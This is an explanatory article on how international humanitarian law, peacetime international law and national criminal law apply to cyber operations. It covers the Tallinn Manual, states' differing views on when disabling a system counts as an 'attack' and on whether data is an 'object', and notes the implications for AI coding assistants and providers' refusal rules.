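# When coding help becomes part of an unlawful cyber operation

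## What is the law of cyber operations, and whom does it bind?

The law of cyber operations governs the use of computer code or networks to cause effects in or through cyberspace. No single treaty contains it. Lawyers draw it from three older bodies of law: international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict; peacetime international law between states; and each country's criminal law. The rules matter for AI coding assistants, which write working programs from a plain description, because the same program can be lawful or criminal depending on facts the description leaves out.

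Suppose a user asks an assistant for a program that erases the control software of a data centre's power system, so that the equipment overheats and burns. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, work through a similar case for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The user's request could be word for word the same in each of these situations:

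| Facts outside the prompt | Law that decides | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime; the owner ordered a test at a decommissioned site | National criminal law | Lawful, because the owner gave permission |
| Peacetime; nobody gave permission | National criminal law | A crime almost everywhere |
| Peacetime; the user works for a government and the data centre is abroad | International law between states, plus the criminal law of the country where the data centre stands | Very probably unlawful under both |
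| War between two states; the user is a soldier and the data centre runs the enemy's weapon simulations | IHL | Possibly lawful, depending on the expected harm to civilians |
| The same war and the same soldier; the data centre holds only social security records | IHL | Unlawful, and potentially a war crime |

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions that Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres have raised.

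### Which law applies, and when

National criminal law is the usual starting point. It applies in peacetime and stays in force during a war, although soldiers generally have immunity for lawful acts of war. In hacking cases, the central issue is authorisation, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it. Most harmful operations remain matters of criminal law. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 survey by Jensen, puts the vast majority of malicious cyber activity far below the threshold of armed conflict and gives the theft of company secrets as a typical case.

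Peacetime international law regulates what states do to one another. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, and a customary rule forbids intervention in another state's affairs. A private hacker breaches neither unless a state is legally responsible for what the hacker does. Lawyers disagree about how far sovereignty protects a state against operations that fall short of force. The experts whose work Jensen surveys held that an agent who enters another country and plants malware there from a USB stick violates that country's sovereignty. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, countered that sovereignty is only a basis for other rules, not a rule that a state can break. Jensen takes a third position, that sovereignty requires different things on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. So if the government employee in the table had only switched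 the data centre off for an afternoon, lawyers would disagree about whether this breached international law.

IHL applies only in armed conflict. Whether a conflict exists depends on the facts, and no government has to declare war first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with this law, discusses cyber operations in a short 2023 paper, *When does international humanitarian law apply*. IHL clearly covers a cyber operation that supports ordinary fighting in an existing conflict. If two states use only cyber operations against each other, experts generally agree that an operation with effects like those of a bomb would begin an international armed conflict. The ICRC's example is an operation that sets a civilian factory on fire and kills people. The law is uncertain if the operation only disrupts infrastructure, and the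 ICRC is waiting to see how states treat such cases.

The threshold is higher for conflicts that involve a non-state armed group, because the violence must reach a certain intensity and the parties must be organised. The ICRC thinks it unlikely that cyber operations alone would meet this threshold with the technology of 2023. A gang that shuts down a water company in a country at peace is therefore a matter for police and prosecutors, however bad the damage.

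IHL is the only one of the three that treats deliberate destruction of an opponent's property as a normal activity to be regulated. This complicates training a model on "the law", because the start of a war adds prohibitions but also makes lawful some acts that would have been serious crimes beforehand.

### What IHL requires of an attacker

The basic concept is the *military objective*. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. A commercial data centre can become a military objective when an army starts running weapon simulations on its servers, and can lose that status when the army moves out.

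*Distinction* is the duty to tell military objectives from civilian objects, and combatants from civilians, and to direct operations only against military objectives and combatants. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Mačák and Rodenhäuser (2023) note in *Towards common understandings* that the International Court of Justice has called the principle "cardinal" and "intransgressible".

*Proportionality* limits attacks on legitimate targets. In Biggio and Kastelic's version of the case, the malware strikes a power grid that feeds two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security data. The expected damage to the civilian centre is incidental harm, and the attack is unlawful if that harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Mačák and Rodenhäuser, both legal advisers at the ICRC, add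 that indirect effects count as well as direct ones. This standard is demanding for attacks on networks, because a failure in one system can spread far.

*Precaution* requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to take practical steps to meet these duties. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must also give effective warning if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if they should expect it to cause excessive harm.

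Distinction and the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians cover all military operations, with narrow exceptions such as espionage. Proportionality and the detailed precautions cover only an "attack", which the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary. They therefore apply to an operation that breaks nothing physical only if it counts as violence. The principles are part of customary law, so they also bind states that never joined the Protocol.

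All of these tests depend on what the attacker knew or could have found out about the target. A program that erases control software may contain the target's network address, but a coding assistant that sees only the program cannot estimate the civilian harm an attack would cause.

### The Tallinn Manual

Lawyers most often consult the Tallinn Manual on how these rules apply to code. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Estonia, invited a group of independent experts to restate the existing law of cyber warfare. The first edition appeared in 2013, and the 2017 edition added the law that applies in peacetime. Its general editor, Schmitt, writes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that it is an unofficial document expressing the experts' opinions, and that neither NATO nor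 any state endorses it.

The manual consists of short rules, each with a commentary. The experts included a rule only if all of them accepted it. The commentary records their disagreements in set phrases, which Jensen, who sat in both groups, explains. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority. "A few" normally means one, sometimes two. Where the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it. A writer who cites a sentence from the commentary as the Tallinn position may therefore be citing a view that only one or two experts held, or that none did.

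The manual has other limits. According to Jensen, the first group came mostly from the Western Hemisphere, and after criticism the organisers added members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus to the second. But the second group wrote the peacetime law. The rules on armed conflict, which matter most for the meaning of "attack", still represent the views of the first group, which last met in July 2012. More than fifty states commented privately on drafts of the second edition but did not endorse the result. The manual also leaves out domestic law, which contains the rules most hackers face.

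A third edition is in preparation. The CCDCOE invited experts from around the world to contribute and said the aim was to reflect all reasonable views.

### Why governments' own statements carry more weight

States make international law and interpret it with authority, as the Tallinn experts unanimously agreed. Customary law forms from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Since most of what they do in cyberspace is secret, their published legal positions are some of the best evidence of that belief. In 2017, Schmitt described such statements as sparse. By the end of 2025, according to Biggio and Kastelic, 36 states had published national positions, and 32 of those addressed IHL. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, puts the total at 37 in October 2026.

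That is still under a fifth of the UN's members, and one state's position does not bind another. But a government's position shows what its own lawyers are likely to advise, which no expert manual can do, and the government can build that position into its military manuals. The positions that address the two questions that matter most for code, the meaning of "attack" and the status of data, conflict with one another.

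Negotiations at the UN have moved slowly. In 2013, a group of government experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. Its successor in 2015 listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming the body of law they come from. A further group expressly linked them to international humanitarian law (IHL) only in 2021. The talks now take place in a permanent body, the UN Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first meetings of the mechanism's two thematic groups for 7–11 December 2026.

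The Mechanism is unlikely to settle the disputed points soon. It works by consensus, so any state can block a text. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes an unresolved split between states that want to implement the existing rules and states that want new binding ones. In July, delegations disagreed even over who should appoint the groups' co-facilitators. UNIDIR's summary of the session, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, records delegations' worries that AI speeds up malicious operations and lowers the barrier for actors with few resources. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* reports that the ICRC told the meeting that IHL already governs cyber operations involving AI, and asked states to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools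 call for further legal limits.

### People, companies and models

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds states and organised armed groups as parties to a conflict. It also binds individuals, including civilians. A hacker who belongs to no armed force or group must still follow it when acting in connection with a war, and can be tried for war crimes. National criminal law also binds individuals and, in many countries, companies.

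An AI model is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty under the Geneva Conventions, form a criminal intent that a court would recognise, or serve a sentence. The ICRC holds that IHL governs operations involving AI, but the obligations fall on the people and organisations that build and use the system. Asking whether a model "participated" in an unlawful attack therefore combines several questions that need separate answers.

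A user's liability depends on what that person did, knew and intended, and on whether anyone entitled to give permission had done so. The provider, the company that trains or offers the model, will usually know far less than the user about what the code will be used for. International criminal courts generally try natural persons, so a company's exposure lies mainly in national law, though its employees could in principle be charged as individuals. The provider's position is unclear enough that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian and human rights law, have urged states and technology companies to clarify their responsibilities, according to Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*.

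No rule of IHL addresses a model, so the provider has to decide how the model should respond to the request. The provider does this through a refusal rule, which is a policy, or the training and filters built from it, that determines which requests the model declines. This rule can be stricter than the law and exclude requests from a soldier whose target is legitimate. It can use the law's distinctions only where someone can establish the facts they depend on. In the data-centre case, the owner's permission is fairly easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether an enemy army is using the servers. Even military intelligence staff, who have far more information than a chat contains, can get that wrong.

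## When does a cyber operation count as an attack?

Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, whether offensive or defensive. Its drafters finished in 1977 and did not have malware in mind, so whether the rules on proportionality and detailed precautions apply to a cyber operation depends on what counts as "violence".

"Attack" has other legal meanings. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, an "armed attack" gives a state the right to use force in self-defence. In the definition of crimes against humanity, an "attack" is a pattern of abuses against civilians and need not involve an army. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* points out that an operation can be an attack under IHL without being an armed attack under the Charter.

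### Why lawyers look at effects

Rule 92 of the second Tallinn Manual applies Article 49 to cyber operations. It treats an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects, even if the method itself is not violent.

Lawyers already had to judge violence by its results when they considered chemical weapons. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, observes that gas releases no blast, yet nobody doubts that using it is an attack. By that test, code that makes a turbine tear itself apart is violent too. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, describe this approach as increasingly well accepted. CCDCOE finds little support for some lawyers' argument that an attack also requires a purpose of causing harm.

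The words "reasonably expected" mean that an operation is judged by the harm expected beforehand, so it can be an attack even if it fails. Gill compares introducing malware to laying a landmine, which is part of the attack even before anyone steps on the mine. By the same logic, a cyber attack begins when someone introduces malware that is likely to cause physical harm, even if the defenders find it before it does any. Writing the malware comes earlier and is not itself the attack.

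Lawyers have said little about how likely the harm must be. Israel asks for "some likelihood of occurrence" and an adequately close causal link, and ignores trivial damage. A program's design, as seen in its code, can be evidence of what its users expected. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was built for industrial control systems, so Wilmshurst and colleagues think it would be difficult to call its impact unintended. It also spread to many civilian computers, but did them almost no harm because it acted only on particular components. NotPetya, a data-wiping program apparently aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, reached more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries.

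### Two power cuts

Code seldom hurts people directly. The harm usually comes later, as a result of the code stopping or misdirecting a machine. The Tallinn experts therefore agreed that deciding whether an operation is an attack involves considering its foreseeable consequences as well as its immediate effect on the targeted system. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have also said that indirect effects matter.

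In 2020, Roy Schöndorf of Israel's justice ministry gave the example of an operation that shuts off the electricity at a military airfield, where the people behind it expect an aircraft to crash as a result. The power system itself is not damaged, and Israel would not regard the outage alone as an attack, but the expected crash means the operation may be one. If no aircraft were flying or due to take off, then in Israel's view, using the same code to cause the same outage would not be an attack.

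If the airfield operation counts as an attack, the attackers must check the target, take precautions, and weigh the danger to anyone living under the flight path. The operation can still be lawful, because a military airfield is normally a military objective.

The ICRC gives the example of an operation against an electricity network that cuts power to a hospital, causing the deaths of patients in intensive care. If those deaths were foreseeable, the operation was an attack even though the hospital was not the target, and a lawyer can reach that conclusion without deciding whether a power cut is "damage". The dispute would be over what the planners should have foreseen. If they planned a two-hour outage and had good grounds to think the hospital's generators would outlast it, they could argue that they did not expect anyone to die, but that argument would be hard to make for an outage planned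 to last for weeks.

The same script might open the circuit breakers at a substation in both examples. Someone reading the script could not tell what the substation supplies, whether the hospital's generators work, or how long the user means to keep the power off.

A step that looks harmless can also be part of an attack, depending on its context. Jamming on its own, for example, would normally fall outside the definition. But in 2007 Israel reportedly used cyber techniques similar to jamming to blind Syrian air defences while its aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor. Gill argues that lawyers should assess such an operation as a whole, just as they treat loading, aiming and firing a gun as one act.

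### When a system stops but nothing breaks

The serious disagreement is about operations that disable a system but are not expected to cause injury or physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic note that few recorded cyber operations have caused physical harm, and that economic harm and loss of functionality are far more common.

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether interfering with a system's functionality counts as damage, according to the passage of the manual quoted in *The Law of Attack in Cyberspace*. Some thought it does not. The majority thought it does if someone must replace physical components to get the system working again. This majority was split on whether it is also damage if the system only needs its software reinstalled. Some experts thought any loss of use is damage, however the object was disabled.

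Governments have drawn the line in different places too. Suppose that malware strikes the control system of a power grid during a war, and that nobody expects injury or physical damage beyond the control system itself. Applying the published definitions gives roughly these results:

| What happens to the control system | Israel | Majority of Tallinn experts | France | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
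| A circuit board burns out | Attack, unless the damage is trivial | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| The board is intact but unusable, and operators must replace it | Probably not an attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Operators must reinstall the software | Not an attack | Split | Attack | Attack |
| The system goes down, then recovers without repair | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack | Attack |
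| The intruder only copies data | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |

Israel's answer in the second row follows from its view that physical damage is a technical fact, which does not depend on how the other side chooses to deal with the fault. France counts an operation that causes a temporary or reversible failure as an attack, but only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. France therefore excludes flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming a radio station. Costa Rica counts any disabling, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", and gives ransomware as an example.

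### How governments divide

Biggio and Kastelic counted 24 states whose national positions mention the notion of attack. They classified six as restrictive and twelve as expansive. The other six either used the term without explaining it or said it needed more study.

The six restrictive states do not all define an attack in the same way. Israel says explicitly that loss of functionality is not enough. Denmark defines an attack by expected injury, death or physical damage, and gives the example of disabling military air traffic control with foreseeable loss of life. Australia, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom ask whether a cyber operation reaches the same threshold as a conventional, or "kinetic", attack or has similar effects. That wording leaves unclear whether using code to switch off a city's power station for a month is an attack. A British lawyer could argue that it is, because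 the effect on the city is much the same as if a bomb had hit the turbine hall.

New Zealand shows how much the count of states in each group depends on interpretation. Its 2020 position includes "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent and irreversible loss, and put New Zealand in the restrictive group. CCDCOE, working from the same sentence, puts it among the states that count disabling a target without physical damage as an attack.

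States in the expansive group differ among themselves. Germany does not require physical damage and includes harmful effects on electronic systems or the information they hold, but it excludes merely entering a network and copying data. Japan is more tentative, saying that operations that destroy or neutralise military targets "may" be attacks, depending on the circumstances. Biggio and Kastelic also cite Japan as treating loss of functionality at medical institutions as an attack, but Japan says only that this may violate IHL, which could be because of rules other than those on attacks.

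The United States has avoided choosing a threshold. Its 2016 statement lists factors to consider, including whether the effects are kinetic, how far they extend and how the operation relates to the conflict.

The ICRC interprets "attack" broadly to include an operation designed to disable a computer or network, whether the attacker uses a bomb or code. This interpretation is influential, but the ICRC cannot bind states to it.

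The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) has been more cautious. Several war crimes in the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, require an "attack". The prosecutor's office issued its policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the office counts an operation as an attack if its actual or potential effects, direct or indirect, include death, injury or damage to civilian objects. The office also counts loss of functionality that foreseeably leads to such harm.

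In its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, published for consultation in March 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor said it did not need to take a position on whether an operation that stops a system without hurting anyone counts as an attack. Wilmshurst and colleagues still call the question unsettled. The judges would decide it in any trial, and the prosecutor's policy does not bind them.

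### What still applies below the threshold

An operation that is not an attack is still a military operation, so the duty of constant care under Article 57 of the Protocol still applies. Biggio and Kastelic accept this under the restrictive reading too. On its own, the duty gives civilians little protection, because the sentence that creates it sets no limit on incidental harm and lists no steps to follow. It would be hard to fault a commander who considered the civilians and went ahead.

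It is less clear whether the principle of distinction also applies, and Biggio and Kastelic give two answers. When they explain the notion of attack, they write that operations below the threshold are still subject to distinction and may be directed only against military objectives. In their second data-centre scenario, where the malware deletes data without physical damage, they write that under the restrictive reading the rules of distinction also don't apply, and only constant care and any special protections remain.

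Israel's position supports the scenario because Israel applies the targeting rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality only to attacks. Several other governments also apply some rules to cyber operations that fall short of an attack. France applies the general principles of international humanitarian law to all its cyber operations in armed conflict. Australia applies military necessity and the general protections civilians have against military operations.

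Gill argues that the principle of distinction covers any military operation whose potential harm to civilians is more than inconsequential or transient. Under this reading, an army could not deliberately wipe a civilian property register, even if a court would not call the deletion violent. He presents this as a personal view on an unresolved question, but it fits the Protocol well. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their *operations* against military objectives only, and "operations" is broader than "attacks". The harm requirement also explains why armies may still spy on civilians or send them propaganda.

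Some prohibitions do not depend on the definition of attack at all:

- An army may not destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The United States applies this rule to cyber operations below the threshold, and the ICC Office of the Prosecutor took the view in its draft that data can be property for this purpose.
- Starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime. Disrupting a drinking-water supply can qualify if the attacker intends starvation, even if nobody starves.
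- Hospitals and medical services have special protection of their own.

If distinction does apply below the threshold, the two readings differ less, because an army could not target a purely civilian power grid under either. The hard case is a grid that serves both a military headquarters and a city. If switching it off is an attack, the army must weigh the harm to the city against the military gain. Otherwise, the army must still take constant care to spare the city, but the proportionality rule does not apply.

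### The arguments for each reading

Israel makes the strongest case for the restrictive reading, arguing from history that "attack" has implied physical damage for as long as it has been a legal term. States have long jammed radios, seized property and imposed economic sanctions without applying the targeting rules to those acts. Disabling a system with code looks more like jamming than bombing, and states have not made a special rule for it. The reading is also fairly easy to apply, since engineers can usually tell whether something physical has broken.

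The expansive reading already gives commanders a reason to switch off a radar by code rather than bomb it. Under that reading both operations are attacks, so the precautions require the attacker to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and a reversible outage will often do less harm than an explosion. This weakens the practical argument for the narrower reading, which is that commanders would have a reason to choose code if it faced fewer legal restrictions than bombing.

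Supporters of the expansive reading argue from the law's purpose. Ireland points out that, under a narrower reading, an operation meant to knock out a civilian electricity, banking or communications network might escape essential rules that protect civilians. The ICRC also argues from context. The Protocol defines a military objective by the advantage of destroying, capturing or *neutralising* it, which suggests that attacks can include putting something out of action. But the same list includes capture, and seizing property has never counted as an attack in itself, which weakens this second argument.

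The limits of the expansive reading are also hard to define. Under Costa Rica's definition, an operation that crashes a server for ten minutes is an attack. Pakistan goes further and includes the use of digital technology to spread fear through disinformation. Such definitions cover operations that look nothing like combat, and an army that had to carry out a full proportionality assessment for each one might stop taking the assessments seriously.

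Lawyers who accept that an operation's effects can make it violent must still decide which effects count, because Article 49 does not specify them. The Tallinn majority's compromise is hard to defend on principle, because it makes whether an operation counts as an attack depend on how the victim's equipment was built. If cyber operations cut power to two cities for a week, and only one city's operators had to replace circuit boards, only that city would have suffered an attack.

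France's test is the most workable of the wider ones. It covers an operation that forces engineers to rebuild a power grid, but not one that disrupts a website only until the traffic stops. It is not yet law for all states, because twelve states with differing definitions are too few to establish a customary rule. But opposition to it is also weak, since Australia, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom could all adopt something close to the French test without contradicting what they have published.

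## Is deleting data an attack on an object?

The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes gives the example of an operation that deletes the database of state pension recipients. Wilmshurst and colleagues repeat the example in their Chatham House paper when they discuss whether data is an "object". Suppose the operation takes place during a war. The pension agency's servers still work and nobody has been hurt, but the agency no longer knows whom to pay.

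The First Additional Protocol protects civilian objects from attack, and its proportionality rule counts incidental damage to them. The usual definition of an attack also refers to damage to objects. If the database is an object, the hackers have deliberately destroyed a civilian one, which is unlawful. If it is not, they may not have carried out an attack, and the lost records would not count as civilian damage in a proportionality assessment. The pensioners would have to rely on weaker or narrower rules, such as the duty of constant care and the ban on needlessly destroying enemy property.

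### Code and content

Software is data too, so almost every cyber operation changes data of some kind. Heather Harrison Dinniss, a scholar of cyber warfare law, addressed this in a 2015 *Israel Law Review* article by dividing data into two categories. Operational-level data, or code, makes hardware work and includes operating systems, applications and industrial control software. Content-level data is information that people can read once a computer has processed it, such as a library catalogue or a medical database.

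*Protection of Data in Armed Conflict* (Geiß and Lahmann, 2021) uses this distinction to narrow the question. When malware corrupts code, the system stops working, so lawyers can treat the system as the target, just as they would treat a building, not its atoms, as the target of a bomb. Whether the operation is an attack then depends on the arguments about loss of functionality. When malware deletes content, the system keeps running but its records are missing, so the main issue is whether data counts as an object.

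The distinction is less clear in practice, because a lawyer could argue that a pension system without its records no longer does its job, even if the software runs perfectly. That argument would probably succeed under Costa Rica's broad definition of an attack and fail under Israel's.

Dinniss placed content outside the law of armed conflict, with few exceptions. Her position protects the pension agency's software more than its records, although the agency can usually reinstall software and may be unable to recreate the records. Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, published in the same journal issue, argues that content must count as an object too. Otherwise the law would not cover weapons logs and logistics data, which an enemy has good military reasons to destroy, or tax records, which it has no such reasons to destroy.

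### How the Tallinn experts divided

Rule 100 of the second Tallinn Manual uses the Protocol's definition of military objectives. In the commentary, most of the experts concluded that "object" does not include data, "at least in the current state of the law". They reasoned that an object is something visible and tangible, and data is neither. In their view, the targeting rules cover an operation against data only if it has a physical effect or stops the system from working.

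Mačák reports that a minority disagreed in the manual's first edition, arguing that data should count as an object for the purposes of targeting. Otherwise, they said, an army could delete valuable civilian datasets without breaking the targeting rules, which would contradict the principle that civilians are protected from the effects of hostilities. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law ought to be.

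That reply relies on how little state practice supports the minority. Mačák points out that the experts did not always require state practice. Most of them accepted that people who organise entirely online could form an organised armed group, although they cited no state that had said so. This is a fair criticism of the manual's method, but it does not show that data is an object, because the experts' mistake may have been to accept online groups too readily without state practice.

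### "Visible and tangible"

The phrase "visible and tangible" does not appear in the Protocol. The experts took it from a 1987 ICRC commentary. Mačák found the word "computer" only twice in the commentary, once about storing treaty texts and once about identity cards. Its writers were probably not considering whether an army could attack a database.

A few paragraphs after the phrase, they explain that they wanted to distinguish a military objective, in the sense of a thing that can be attacked, from an objective in the sense of an aim. An army cannot claim that a block of flats is a lawful target just because destroying it would defeat the enemy's aim of keeping up morale. Mačák argues that data is a thing in this sense, as the block of flats is. Someone can check whether a file exists or has changed, as they can with a bridge, while morale is a matter of judgement.

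Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, answered both critics in the same issue with *The Notion of ‘Objects’ during Cyber Operations* (2015). The paper defends the majority's more cautious claim that existing law could not be definitively interpreted to include data. According to *Scenario 12* of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of worked cases hosted by the CCDCOE, Schmitt also said that the "visible and tangible" test had influenced the experts but had not decided the matter. They also relied on the ordinary meaning of "object", a word few people would use for a spreadsheet.

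Some supporters of the wider view respond that lawyers already use "object" more broadly than ordinary speakers do, since in this area of law it covers animals and places. This gives little support for including data, because even a mountain pass is, as Schmitt notes, visible and tangible, which data is not.

Mačák finds some support in the Protocol's other official languages. The Arabic, Chinese and Russian texts use a word for "object", but the French and Spanish texts use *bien*, meaning a good or piece of property. Quebec's civil code states that *biens* may be incorporeal. All six texts are equally authoritative, so the French wording doesn't override the English, but it makes physical form seem less essential to the concept.

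Ori Pomson defends the majority's position on historical grounds in a 2023 article, "*'Objects'? The Legal Status of Computer Data under International Humanitarian Law*". According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's summary, Pomson gives particular weight to what the drafters of the 1970s would have meant by "object" and denies that the meaning has changed since.

This is a better defence than the phrase from the commentary, but a 2009 judgment of the International Court of Justice counts against it. The court held that when states use a generic term in a treaty of very long duration, they should generally be presumed to have intended its meaning to evolve. "Object" is a very generic term. Mačák adds that Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2006 to the Protocol's rule on civilians who take part in fighting. But the presumption only allows the meaning to change. Someone still has to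 show that it has changed, and the best evidence would be how governments now use the word.

### The argument from purpose

The other main argument for treating data as an object is that the Protocol exists to protect the victims of war, and the part that contains these rules exists to protect civilians. In Mačák's view, if data is not an object, an army could lawfully delete a digital land register even though it could not lawfully burn a paper one.

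Schmitt had already argued that such a reading would cover too much. In a 2011 article, he gave the example of deleting an innocuous email, which he thought surely could not be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Mačák answers by imagining the same message on paper. A private letter is plainly an object, and an army may not target it. But if the letter burns when the army shells a post office that enemy troops have occupied, its loss is incidental damage that will hardly ever make the attack disproportionate, and the same would be true of the email.

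The existing rules already deal with trivial objects, which answers most but not all of the objection. Armies seldom have a reason to destroy one letter, but they may well want to delete or alter large amounts of unimportant civilian data, for example while breaking into a network to reach something else. Counting every deleted file could be a considerable burden, even if the files rarely changed the result.

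The law also has purposes other than protecting civilians. Biggio and Kastelic describe it as a balance between humanity and military necessity, and deleting data can be a less deadly way to weaken an enemy than bombing. Geiß and Lahmann record the argument that states would resist a rule that took this option away. The argument fails for military data, because an army may destroy military objects. It applies only where the army wants to delete civilian data, which the wider reading is meant to prevent.

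### What governments say

Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had expressed a view on whether data is an object. Seven read "object" broadly enough to include data, two said the question needed more consideration, and two, Israel and Denmark, said data is not an object. Both accept that deleting data can still be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects, so wiping the flight data that keeps two aircraft apart could qualify.

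Chatham House names three states on the restrictive side, adding Chile. The difference probably comes from the documents each paper used. Chile gave its view in January 2020 in a reply to a questionnaire from a legal committee of the Organization of American States, whereas Biggio and Kastelic counted published national positions. The same problem affects the count of states that favour the wider reading. The two papers together list eight, one more than the count of seven: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Finland, France, Germany, Norway and Romania. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, Norway's view comes from a 2013 military manual.

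States that take the expansive view differ in what they say. France and Germany treat data as an object under the principle of distinction. Austria and Colombia say that civilian data is protected from attack unless it becomes a military objective. Costa Rica lists the kinds of data it means, including medical, bank, social security, tax and corporate records.

These statements weaken the majority's position. In 2015, Schmitt could fairly say that the law had not advanced far enough, but since then most of the governments that have chosen between the two views have chosen the wider one. These governments are still too few to settle customary law, and they do not include all the countries with the most active cyber forces. The United States, for instance, is on neither paper's list.

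### Essential civilian data

The ICRC makes a narrower argument than Mačák's. It considers the status of civilian data unresolved, but says that leaving *essential* civilian data unprotected would create an important gap and run against the purpose of IHL. Its examples include social security data, tax records, bank accounts, companies' client files and election records. It also argues that digital files should not get less protection than the paper files they replace.

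Chatham House calls the comparison with paper perhaps simplistic, because digital data is transient and can exist in several systems at once. Burning the only paper copy of a register destroys the register, but if hackers delete a pension database and the agency restores it from a backup an hour later, it is hard to say what they destroyed. The comparison works well if they delete every copy.

Limiting the rule to essential data is practical because it excludes trivial data such as an innocuous email, but the limit is harder to derive from the treaty. The Protocol protects civilian objects regardless of their importance, a garden shed as well as a waterworks. If data is an object, unimportant data should be one too. The "essential" limit therefore looks like a compromise that states could agree on, and the ICRC has urged them to agree that civilian data is protected. Until they do, it is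 uncertain whether data such as a university's examination results would count as essential.

Chatham House reports that the ICC prosecutor, in a policy document, takes no position on whether data alone can be an object and will bear in mind how state practice develops. Under the policy, deleting data could still be a war crime if it could lead to civilian deaths or damage to a civilian object. If a pension database were deleted, prosecutors would therefore have to connect the missing records to physical harm or use a different charge.

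Deleting data might fall under the separate crime of destroying enemy property, since data can be property under the office's 2025 draft. That position is open to challenge. Mačák notes that most of the first Tallinn group thought data was not, strictly speaking, property under the law of occupation, though a minority thought it could be.

### The two data centres

Biggio and Kastelic test the readings on their case of soldiers who plan to use data-wiping malware against a power grid's control system. The grid feeds two data centres, one for military simulations and one for social security records.

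In their first scenario, the planners expect the power equipment inside both centres to fail and start fires. Everyone agrees that this is an attack, because it will cause physical damage. The readings differ on what the attackers may aim at and which losses they must count:

| Rule | Data is not an object | Data is an object |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The military centre's building, servers and computers can be targets if they meet the definition of a military objective | The simulation software and its data can be targets too, but civilian data cannot |
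| Proportionality | Count the physical damage to the civilian centre | Count the physical damage and the lost civilian data |
| Precautions | Minimise the physical damage | Minimise the loss of civilian data as well |

Treating data as an object changes the proportionality assessment only if the lost records make otherwise acceptable civilian harm excessive. Suppose the civilian centre is a small building that stands empty at night but holds the only copy of the social security records of several million people. If data is not an object, the civilian damage is limited to the building and its servers. Counting the records as well makes the damage enormous, and the attack could easily be disproportionate. If the government keeps good copies elsewhere, the two readings will usually give the same answer.

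In the second scenario, the same malware is expected to delete data without causing any physical damage. Biggio and Kastelic now combine the restrictive views of "attack" and "data" in one column and the expansive views in the other:

| Rule | Restrictive reading | Expansive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an attack? | No | Yes |
| Distinction | Does not apply | Only military data may be a target, and malware that spreads uncontrollably through civilian data is unlawful |
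| Proportionality | Does not apply | The loss of civilian data must not be excessive |
| Precautions | Only constant care | All the precautions apply |

On the restrictive reading, the soldiers could deliberately wipe the social security records, provided they took constant care and broke no special protection. On the expansive reading, targeting those records would be unlawful regardless of the military advantage. Gill and several governments would dispute the entry for distinction, because they apply that principle to some operations that are not attacks.

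The second scenario does not isolate the question about data, however, because the malware also stops the grid's control system from working. A state could accept that loss of functionality makes an operation an attack and still deny that data is an object. That state would apply the targeting rules to the operation but leave the deleted records out of the proportionality assessment. The two columns omit this middle position because they combine the views on functionality and data.

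### When the target is military data

The Cyber Law Toolkit gives a cleaner test case, a fictional civil war in which an armed group deletes three sets of data: the army's records of where its warships and aircraft are and how ready they are to fight; the national registry used for benefits, voting and tax; and everything on the servers of the state's main press agency.

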